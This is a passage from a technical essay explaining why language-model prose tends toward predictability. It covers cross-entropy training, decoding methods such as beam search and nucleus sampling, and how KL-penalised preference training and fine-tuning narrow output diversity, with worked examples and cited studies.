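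A reader who has the same model needs only the prompt, as Hobart observed. The reader could regenerate the text, apart from differences due to random sampling, much as the receiver of Shannon's digits of π could compute them. This assumes that running the model again takes little compute and that the writer didn't spend hours checking its answer.

### The reader's charity

Boudry's main complaint is that machine prose exploits what philosophers call the principle of charity. Readers who meet a vague or odd sentence normally assume that the writer meant something sensible and try to work out what. Boudry argues that they therefore notice there is "nobody home" only if they go slowly and examine each sentence.

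The resignation letter shows how this can do more harm than losing information. Her employer reads that she wants more time with her family, assumes that she chose to mention it, and offers her shorter hours. But the phrase came from the model, and she is resigning because she is moving abroad. The letter carried at most 1 bit of information about her reason, but it changed his beliefs by more than that and made him more confident in the wrong reason.

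Some people don't think readers should care whether a person wrote a text. In *Show Us the Prompts* (2026), the Quillette essay that the post introduces, Boudry cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects that soon hardly anyone will mind, and the essayist Richard Hanania, who makes a possible exception only for memoirs. Boudry has enjoyed machine-written poems, stories and jokes, sometimes more because he knew their origin, but he loses interest in a persuasive essay when he learns that a machine wrote it.

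Readers who want only a good argument can side with Cowen and Hanania, since they can check an argument without knowing who made it. But much persuasive writing also depends on trust in a witness's account or an expert's choice of what to stress, so it matters which choices the writer made. Boudry proposes that writers publish their prompts. The woman's employer would then have seen that she had never mentioned her family.

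## Theory of prediction: training, sampling and the most probable text

Chiang and Stech both expect a model to fill the gaps in a prompt with generic material. The mathematics of training does not support the common explanation that a program trained to predict the next word must come to favour predictable words. A model can still drift towards expected text if it learns rare events badly, if the prompt does not make clear who is writing, or if the program that picks the tokens favours probable ones.

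### What prediction training rewards

Suppose people finish "She put the letter in the" with "envelope" 50% of the time, "drawer" 30% and "fire" 20%. Someone betting on the next word should always say "envelope", which would be right half the time. Someone who guessed each word as often as people use it would be right only 38% of the time. If developers rewarded models for correct guesses, the models would learn to say "envelope".

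Pretraining instead scores a model by the surprisal of the token that the human writer chose, which is called its loss. The average loss over human text is the cross-entropy, or log loss. If p stands for the human probabilities and q for the model's, it has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy of human text, H(p), does not depend on the model. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, point out that minimising the loss is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of human text.

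In the letter example, a model with the human probabilities has a loss of 1.49 bits. A model that gives the most likely word too much probability, with 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, has a loss of 1.58 bits, and so does one that treats all three words as equally likely. A model that allows only "envelope" has an infinite loss. Training therefore penalises a model for being too predictable as well as too random. Text sampled from an ideal model at temperature 1 would be, on average, exactly as surprising as the text the model learned from.

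*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that a base model's calibration should extend from tokens to meanings. If the model gives the same answer to a question 70% of the time, in various wordings, that answer should be right for about 70% of such questions. The theory requires the model to be able, in effect, to predict its own spread of answers before it starts to write. It covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but gives no reason to expect this calibration after reinforcement learning.

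### Rare events

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check whether a model assigns rare sentences the right probability. To avoid this problem, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language with known probabilities. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that language.

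The new models gave other sentences from the language too little probability. Some shortfall is inevitable, since its average is the KL divergence, but it was larger for rarer sentences. The missing probability went to malformed sentences rather than to the most common ones. More training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Such a model writes too few odd but sensible sentences, such as one about a pond full of Diet Coke (Weaver's desirable uncertainty), and too much nonsense (his undesirable uncertainty).

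Errors also build up as a text gets longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models with up to 72 billion parameters the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. They sampled continuations of up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 1. The continuations were more surprising than human text under the models' own probabilities, and the gap widened with length. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported the same drift in GPT-2 and an older network.

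Cao and colleagues suggest that generated text starts to go wrong when a model picks an item that appeared only once in its training data. The model has to give such items some probability, but it has little data on what should follow them. More training data reduces the error only slowly, because it also introduces new rare items. In their simplified model of the process, a tenfold reduction in the error takes about ten billion times as much data for stories, but only a thousand times as much for computer code, in which rare items are less common. Their measurements roughly matched these predictions, though they had only three datasets.

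Imperfect training makes raw samples too surprising, and the drift towards expected text comes from the usual correction, which is to suppress improbable tokens. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8, entropy fell but the loss on human text rose, because people sometimes use the suppressed words. They prove that a program could in principle reduce entropy without this rise in loss if it penalised tokens according to how much uncertainty they would cause later. But this is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token.

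### Averaging over unknown writers

Almost anyone could have typed a prompt such as "Write a story about a letter". *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, describes a model's style as a weighted mixture of the styles of the writers in its training data. This resembles Chiang's remark that a program averages the choices of other writers, but the mixture averages their probabilities rather than their choices.

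If three equally common writers each finish the letter sentence with "envelope" 40% of the time, they may still differ the rest of the time, when one writes "fire", another "drawer" and the third "piano". When the context doesn't show which of them is writing, a model gives "envelope" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other words 0.2. The entropy of this mixture is 1.92 bits, about twice the 0.97 bits of any one writer. If the model draws "fire", only one of the three could have written it, and an ideal model would continue in that writer's style. Sampling at temperature 1 therefore imitates a randomly chosen writer, who may be an interesting one.

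Greedy decoding from the same mixture always produces "envelope", although each writer uses another word more often. *Transcendence* (2024) describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts whose work a model has learned from, and shows that this vote can outperform the best of them. The vote is useful when the experts make different mistakes, but in prose it also removes each writer's personal preferences.

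A longer prompt can help the model identify the writer. *SoK* reports that, under certain technical conditions, a suitably long prompt can make a model behave like any one author in the mixture. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model on each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than the other models did. A short request does not give a model this kind of information about the writer.

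### The likeliest run of coin flips

The most probable text can be atypical, just as the most probable sequence of flips of a biased coin can be. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a surprisal of 0.15 bits per flip. But a run of 100 flips usually contains about ten tails. Each tail has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, so a run with ten tails averages 0.47 bits per flip, which is the coin's entropy.

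| Result of 100 flips | Probability | Surprisal per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 1 in 38,000 | 0.15 bits |
| One particular run with ten tails | 1 in 130 trillion | 0.47 bits |
| Any run with exactly ten tails | 13 in 100 | 0.47 bits |

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable run of 100 flips, or the mode, is all heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular run with ten tails, but there are 17 trillion such runs, so together they are far more likely than the mode. The runs whose average surprisal per flip is close to the entropy of a flip form the typical set. About 94% of runs of 100 flips have between 5 and 15 tails. With more flips, the share of tails in a typical run gets closer to 10%, while the mode still has no tails.

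A result similar to the one for coin flips holds for text, even though each word depends on the words before it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that the log-perplexity of a long sampled text, which is its average surprisal per token, converges to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew the tokens. A token's surprisal may be above or below the entropy at that step, but the expected difference is zero whatever came before, so the differences average out over a long text. In tests on GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the two quantities stayed close even when the text was repetitive or ungrammatical.

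Llama had memorised parts of *Alice in Wonderland* so well that it gave the next token in one excerpt an average probability of about 99%. Even so, Mudireddy and colleagues calculate that random sampling would probably depart from the book after about 100 tokens.

A model's typical texts are a vanishingly small share of all grammatical ones. The same would be true of any writer who finds some sentences more likely than others, so this isn't evidence of blandness. The theorem also doesn't determine how high the entropy is. If later training narrows a model's distributions, its sampled text will become correspondingly more predictable.

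### Generic replies

Early chatbots often gave replies close to the most probable text. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained networks on 23 million snippets of Twitter conversation and on film subtitles. They chose replies with beam search, which repeatedly extends partial texts by one word and keeps the most probable ones (200 in this case). The subtitle model's top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained that phrase, yet it and three other stock sentences made up 32% of all the replies.

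The phrase fits almost any question, whereas specific answers have to share the remaining probability with countless alternatives. Li and colleagues therefore scored a reply T to a message S by

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T),

where λ sets the penalty for replies that are common whatever the message. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 2% as a reply to "How old are you?" and 1% as a reply in general, while "Twenty-five" has 0.5% and 0.01%. With λ at 1, "I don't know" scores 1 bit and "Twenty-five" scores 5.6. Averaged over all messages and replies, this score is the mutual information between them.

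The penalty led to ungrammatical replies, so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first few words. On the subtitle data, the number of different word pairs per 100 words rose from 1.4 to 6.6. Another version drew up a list of probable replies and favoured those from which a second network could best predict the message. On Twitter data, this version raised the figure from 10.7 to 27. Human judges preferred its replies to those of the ordinary system, but they had been told to favour specific replies over generic ones.

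Li and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective for generic replies, but they trained the networks in the usual way and changed only how the program chose among replies. The networks already assigned some probability to specific answers, but the search for the most probable reply did not select them.

### Empty translations

Beam search does not always find the most probable text, because it discards partial texts that might have turned out best. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced an exact search, which always finds it. This search abandons a partial translation only when it is already less probable than the best complete one found so far, since further words can only lower the probability. In a test on 2,169 English sentences, the model's most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of them. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with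 human translations, exact search scored 2.1, against 30.3 for beam search with ten candidates. With a larger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

As with the coin, the probabilities multiply, so if each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more probable, although random sampling would produce an empty one only about once in a thousand attempts.

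Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious fault in the model, which did not properly account for whether a translation conveyed the source. Much of the damage came from a bias towards short output. In a test on about half of the sentences, they made the exact search match the length of the human translation, and it scored slightly higher than beam search, at 37.9 against 37.0. A source sentence leaves a translator fairly little freedom, so the most probable wording of the right length can be a good one.

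### Repetition and nucleus sampling

A story or an article can continue in many ways. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They measured the passages' perplexity under GPT-2 itself and counted how many ended in a repeating phrase.

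| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

A news story about unicorns, generated with beam search, ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Each repetition made the next one more probable, and because beam search looks for probable text, it stayed in the loop. Sampling at temperature 1 avoided the loops, but its text often made little sense. One passage, for example, mentioned a migration of "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. The sampled text was also 0.88 bits per token more surprising than human writing.

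Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to exclude such improbable tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold and samples from that set. In the letter example, with a threshold of 75%, it keeps "envelope" and "drawer", which together have 80%, and rescales them to 62.5% and 37.5%. The program can then never write "fire". The number of tokens kept varies with the context, whereas top-k sampling always keeps the same number.

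*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why cutoffs work. It proves that discarding every token below some probability can guarantee that all the tokens a program picks are possible in real text. However, the cutoff may discard some tokens that a person might have written.

GPT-2's raw samples were less predictable than human writing, and the cutoff in nucleus sampling offset this, bringing the perplexity of its text close to that of human text. If a model's probabilities were already accurate, the same cutoff would usually make its text more predictable than human writing.

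Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. This may be true, but chance alone could produce the same result. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, yet that sequence almost never occurs. Holtzman and colleagues also argue that training on individual words forces models to favour "the lowest common denominator". However, their samples at temperature 1 were more surprising than human text, which is evidence against this.

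### Text of average surprisal

Meister and colleagues use the term "probability–quality paradox" for the finding that the quality of text rises with its probability up to a point and then falls. In 2022 they proposed that text seems human when its surprisal is close to the entropy of the model. They generated stories with GPT-2 and summaries of news articles with BART, using different methods of picking tokens. For each method and task, five people rated 200 texts. Stories whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy received higher ratings, and the lowest-rated stories tended to have too little surprisal. But greedy decoding and beam search also cause repetition, so the raters may have been reacting to the repetition.

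The following year, *Locally Typical Sampling*, by Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, turned the idea into a method. At each step, the program ranks the tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy of the distribution, and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a threshold. In the letter example, "drawer", at 1.74 bits, is closer to the entropy of 1.49 bits than "envelope", at 1 bit. With a threshold of 0.2, the program would always write "drawer", even though "envelope" is the most probable word.

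At that threshold, human raters gave GPT-2 Large's stories an average score of 4.15 out of 5. Its stories from nucleus sampling at 95% averaged 4.13, and stories by people averaged 4.12. The standard error was 0.02, so the differences are too small to show that any of the three was better. The rule can also produce the mode. For the biased coin, heads is much closer to the entropy than tails is, so a threshold of 0.2 gives 100 heads.

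### How assistants pick tokens now

Some developers no longer let users push a model towards its most probable text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, launched in September 2026, allows only a temperature of 1 or a nucleus threshold of 0.99, which removes at most 1% of the probability at each step (AWS, *Claude Fable 5.1*). Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, nucleus and top-k settings (OpenRouter, *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*).

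Mode-seeking settings therefore can't explain predictable prose from a model sampled at temperature 1 with such a slight cutoff. The cause would have to be the probabilities themselves, which post-training changes. In tests by Cao and colleagues, instruction-tuned models had lower entropy than their base versions and higher loss on human text, much like the effect of lowering the temperature.

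## Theory of preference training: why rewards narrow the output

Unlike the pretraining loss, a reward for answers that judges like does not penalise a model for being too predictable. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the rest, the model gets the most reward by giving that answer every time. Developers usually counter this with a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities, so how much variety remains depends largely on how large the penalty is relative to the rewards.

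### From judgements to rewards

Developers usually turn judges' comparisons of two answers into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other are e raised to the difference between the answers' rewards. If 80% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 4 to 1, so A's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A separate reward model learns to predict the rewards of new answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model but has the same optimum.

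*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that when the average reward is the only objective, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. A more accurate reward or a wider search wouldn't prevent this, because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average.

The standard remedy is to maximise

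average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀),

where p₀ stands for the model's probabilities before this training and p for those afterwards. The number β is the price of each unit of divergence. By convention, the divergence here uses natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.44 bits.

### The best compromise

To find the model that maximises this quantity, define a new distribution over complete answers y with rewards r(y):

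p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z.

Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

The model cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best model is p*, where the divergence is zero. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that the formula only reweights answers the old model could already give, because it multiplies the old probabilities.

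Training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of any two answers over the other by exp(reward gap/β). With a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.05, the factor is e², or about 7.4. In the letter example, suppose each word is a complete answer and judges score "drawer" 0.1 above the other two. The probability of "drawer" rises from 30% to 76%, and the entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.00 bits.

Rewards can also add variety. If "fire" scored about 0.046 more than "envelope", and "drawer" about 0.026 more, the three words would become equally likely and the entropy would rise to 1.58 bits. Whether the penalised objective narrows the output therefore depends on the rewards and β. It does if judges favour answers that were already common, or favour any answers strongly enough compared with β.

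### Weak penalties and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings produce a concentrated optimum even with perfect training and unlimited computing power. One reason is a weak KL penalty. They describe a penalty coefficient, β, of 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output over the lower-reward one by more than 10⁴³.

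Some developers have tried to keep more variety by reversing the divergence to KL(p₀ ‖ p), which becomes infinite if the new model drops an old answer entirely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

β p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to two answers that were equally likely before training, one of which has a reward 0.1 higher than the other.

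| β | Share of the better answer, usual penalty | Share of the better answer, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 70.7% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 80.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95.2% |
| 0.001 | Practically 100% | 99.5% |

The reversed penalty is gentler, but at a β of 0.001 the slightly worse answer still appears only once in 200 attempts.

The other case GX-Chen and colleagues consider is equal rewards, which are common in tasks where a program can check the answer and score it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Suppose a model gives a familiar correct proof 15% of the time, an unusual correct proof 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If training with a small β removes nearly all the wrong answers, the model will give the familiar proof about 94% of the time and the unusual one about 6%. The ratio is still 15 to 1, and neither a smaller β nor the reversed penalty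 changes it.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. But the correct proofs have the same relative probabilities as in the old model, and the unusual one is six times as common. Equal rewards explain why an ideal learner would not make the correct answers equally likely, but they can't explain why a model would stop giving some of them.

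### How a majority takes over

When judges disagree, the same optimum exaggerates the majority's preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) combines the optimum with the Bradley–Terry model. If the model gave two answers equally often before training, their odds after training are the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β, so the model matches the judges' split only when β is 1. The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β in preference training, which makes the power between 10 and 100. If 80% of judges prefer one answer, a β of 0.1 turns their odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to 1, and the model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. At the same β, a majority of 55% becomes 88%.

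Slocum and colleagues expect the same effect in choices that hardly matter, such as between two synonyms, and say the optimal model would pick one word nearly every time. This requires at least a slight preference, since an even split leaves the original proportions unchanged. If preferences split 52 to 48, the favoured word would be used 69% of the time at a β of 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at 0.01.

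The optimum also strengthens Stech's account of bland prose, in which raters score the cautious answer half a point higher on average than the unusual one. If the reward is the average rating and β is 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the cautious answer over the unusual one by about 148.

Exaggerating the majority's preference is useful when disagreement is mostly error. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this may have been noise. If so, a model that follows the majority makes fewer mistakes than a randomly chosen rater. The same exaggeration is harmful when the minority has different tastes, and the comparisons alone don't show whether raters disagreed because of error or taste.

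Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety. The negative of the KL divergence is the sum of the new model's entropy and the average log-probability of its answers under the old model. A single coefficient, β, multiplies both terms. Lowering β to give the reward more weight also lowers the credit for entropy, which leaves the penalty too weak to preserve variety, while raising β also holds the model closer to its earlier habits. Slocum and colleagues propose giving each term its own weight. Removing the penalty would eliminate the credit for entropy altogether, and Korbak and colleagues had already described how a model trained on reward alone collapses onto a small set of high-reward answers.

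### Judges who prefer familiar text

So far, nothing requires judges to prefer the answers that were already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias. They model the reward as

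r(y) = true quality + α ln p₀(y),

plus an error term, using the base model's probability as a measure of how familiar a text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

Among equally good answers, the new model's probabilities are proportional to the old ones raised to a power. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the power is 6. If the old model divided its answers 60–40 between two equally good jokes, the new one divides them about 92–8. In the letter example, the probabilities become 95%, 4% and 0.4%, and the entropy falls to 0.30 bits. This is like lowering the temperature to one-sixth, except that it applies to whole answers instead of one token at a time.

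Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real judgements using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score. Within these pairs, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness score. The estimated α was 0.57 when they measured probability with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. The margin of error was 0.07 in both cases, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

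However, two equally correct answers can differ in helpfulness, for example because one is clearer. A base model may give clearer text a higher probability, so α could reflect some real quality as well as bias.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimates use log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If judges respond to the average per token, the power for an answer of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). With an α of 0.57, a β of 0.1 and 100 tokens, the power is about 1.06 instead of 6.7, which is comparable to sampling at a temperature of 0.95 instead of 0.15. Judges would still push the model towards familiar text, but much less than the two-joke example suggests.

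More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the reward model would have accurately learned what the judges prefer. If judges preferred unfamiliar text, α would be negative and the same formula would spread the model's answers more evenly. The paper finds no built-in tendency in either direction in supervised fine-tuning, which can leave a model with too little variety or too much.

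### Losing answers along the way

The optimum is where perfect training would end. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at how the probabilities change during training. They reduce the model to a list of answers with one adjustable score each, which softmax turns into probabilities. They then raise the average reward in very small steps, with no KL penalty. At each moment, the score of an answer changes at the rate

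p(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

The factor p(y) appears because training can reward an answer only as often as the model gives it. A common answer therefore gains probability faster than an equally good rare one.

Suppose a model gives good answer A 40% of the time, equally good answer B 20% and a bad answer 40%. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 0.6. A's score rises at a rate of 0.16 and B's at 0.08. If training continues to follow the equation, A is about 8 times as common as B when 99% of the answers are good, and 23 times as common at 99.9%. At the optimum with a KL penalty, A would still be only twice as common as B.

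Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their equation does not show this. If every answer has the same reward, each reward equals the average, so the scores do not change. They also write that the equation holds regardless of any KL penalty, but a penalty changes the objective, and they later acknowledge that the penalty opposes collapse.

They also tested the idea on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each attempt against others in its group, ended up in one region most of the time, even with an entropy bonus. Their proposed correction divides each reward by how often the answer occurs.

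Random sampling can reduce variety even after a model has stopped making mistakes. Training draws one of the correct answers and rewards it, which makes it more likely to come up again. No answer becomes more likely on average, but chance gains make the distribution less even. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the expected distance from an even spread never shrinks from one such step to the next. They also trained a small network to find routes between 100 points. It reached 100% accuracy on its training tasks and kept losing variety until it gave only one route for each pair of points. With a KL penalty, it kept many routes but made more mistakes.

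### Does the penalty protect variety?

Some theorists credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse, while others say the penalised objective causes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the original model could give, and concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula but say the objective leads to collapse by design.

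Both results are correct, because a probability can be above zero and still be negligible. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, the weaker of two answers remains possible, but no user will ever see it. With a β of 1, the same answer appears almost half the time. The proof that nothing disappears holds in both cases, so it doesn't show how much variety remains.

Developers don't always choose β directly. According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first project to use this method on language models set a target for the divergence. The program raised β when the model had moved too far from its original probabilities and lowered it when the model had moved too little. Some recent work on reasoning models omits the penalty, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

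Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how training with a penalty can lead to collapse even when the optimum is varied. When every answer scores either 1 or 0, shrinking the penalty's weight β moves the optimum toward the old model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in their old proportions. But a network may be unable to represent that distribution. If β is small, accuracy then outweighs the penalty, and the easiest way for the network to be accurate is to repeat a few safe answers.

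Dymetman's demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model being trained sees only the previous token when it chooses the next, so it can't check the first token when it chooses the last. At a β of 0.2, it produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, since copying the previous token always gives a correct sequence. At 0.1, 97% of its outputs were 000. The filtered old model would have given about 49% of the probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

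*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing to the direction of the divergence between the model and its target. Maximising the penalised reward amounts to minimising KL(p ‖ p*), which heavily penalises answers that the target makes improbable but only lightly penalises leaving out some probable ones. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible enough model can reach the target with either direction. The direction therefore matters most when the model can't match the target, as in Dymetman's example. But reversing the direction in that example barely improves accuracy. The version of the limited model that best covers the correct sequences is right only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the old model.

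A more capable model can have the same problem. When Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the filtered distribution, but it still collapsed when trained with a small β. The early steps raised accuracy so quickly that the model settled near a single sequence before approaching the varied optimum. Starting with a larger β and then reducing it preserved much more variety.

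## Comparisons of the same model before and after each training stage

Researchers measure how much post-training narrows a model's output by comparing versions of the model saved before and after each stage. In an early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that preference training by reinforcement learning helped models handle new inputs but made their outputs less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed one base model through three kinds of post-training to find out where variety is lost.

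### Three routes from one base model

The base model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published with its training data and intermediate versions. The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. Both routes consist of supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

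Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and removed any written-out reasoning. Their main score, semantic diversity, is one minus the average embedding similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt, so it is zero when all 16 answers have the same embedding. The base model averaged 0.32. The table gives each stage's average effect as a percentage of the base model's score.

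| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The largest loss came at supervised fine-tuning on the Think route, before any reinforcement learning on Olmo 3. This stage trains a model to match its examples, so uniform examples make its outputs more uniform. The Think examples were about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Both had been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have already made their traces less varied.

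The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety largely because training had not changed them much, so their 93% does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50% to 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

### Training data as well as method

Supervised fine-tuning on the Instruct route used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, drawn from a wider range of sources than on the Think route. The method was the same, but the Instruct model ended this stage with more variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that the data matter as well as the method.

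The Instruct model, however, started this stage from the already fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. The Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and the new examples raised the average to 62%. The −38% in the table is therefore a large loss followed by a partial recovery. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety with one set of examples and increased it with the next, so the method alone does not determine whether variety rises or falls. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports this reading. In its experiments, further fine-tuning brought models closer to the variety of the target data, whether they had started with too little or too much.

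Preference training reduced diversity more in the Instruct model than in the Think model, but the Instruct model had more diversity before that stage. Both ended with about a third of the original diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the training data determine when a model loses diversity and how abruptly, but not how much it keeps in the end. Two training routes are weak evidence for this, especially since one branches off from the other.

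Karouzos and colleagues also did not test the effect of data directly, which would require changing the examples and keeping everything else the same. The routes also differ in the form of the answer, since only the Think model reasons first. To check whether this mattered, they made the Think models skip their reasoning. Variety did not return on most tasks, and they conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights and not in the practice of writing out its reasoning.

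Summaries are an exception in their own figures. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity on summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But quality dropped, and a judge model rated only 12.5% of the summaries better than the reference summaries, down from 38% with reasoning. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore come from bad summaries.

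All these tests used a temperature of 0.6, while the recommended setting for the base model is 1. The lower temperature cut the base model's semantic diversity by 11%, which is small compared with a loss of 62%. A more serious limitation is that all the models came from one family and were the same size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) extends the basic finding to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The post-trained models' continuations of "Once upon a time" had much lower semantic diversity than those of their base models. The larger post-trained models were mostly less diverse than the smaller ones.

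### Stories with more words and fewer meanings

On story prompts, the semantic diversity of Olmo 3 fell from 0.54 to 0.20 after post-training on both the Think and Instruct routes. By a related measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from either finished model were as varied as about 2.6. But on the Think route, a length-adjusted score for the variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so someone who counted only different phrases would conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

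The base model's low score for vocabulary is partly a result of the sampling settings. At its recommended settings, it scored 0.36, still far below 0.80. The finished models' stories still told of different events, even though their embeddings were close together. Karouzos and colleagues also used a program that judges whether sentences in matching positions contradict each other, and by that measure the finished models' stories contradicted each other nearly as much as the base model's.

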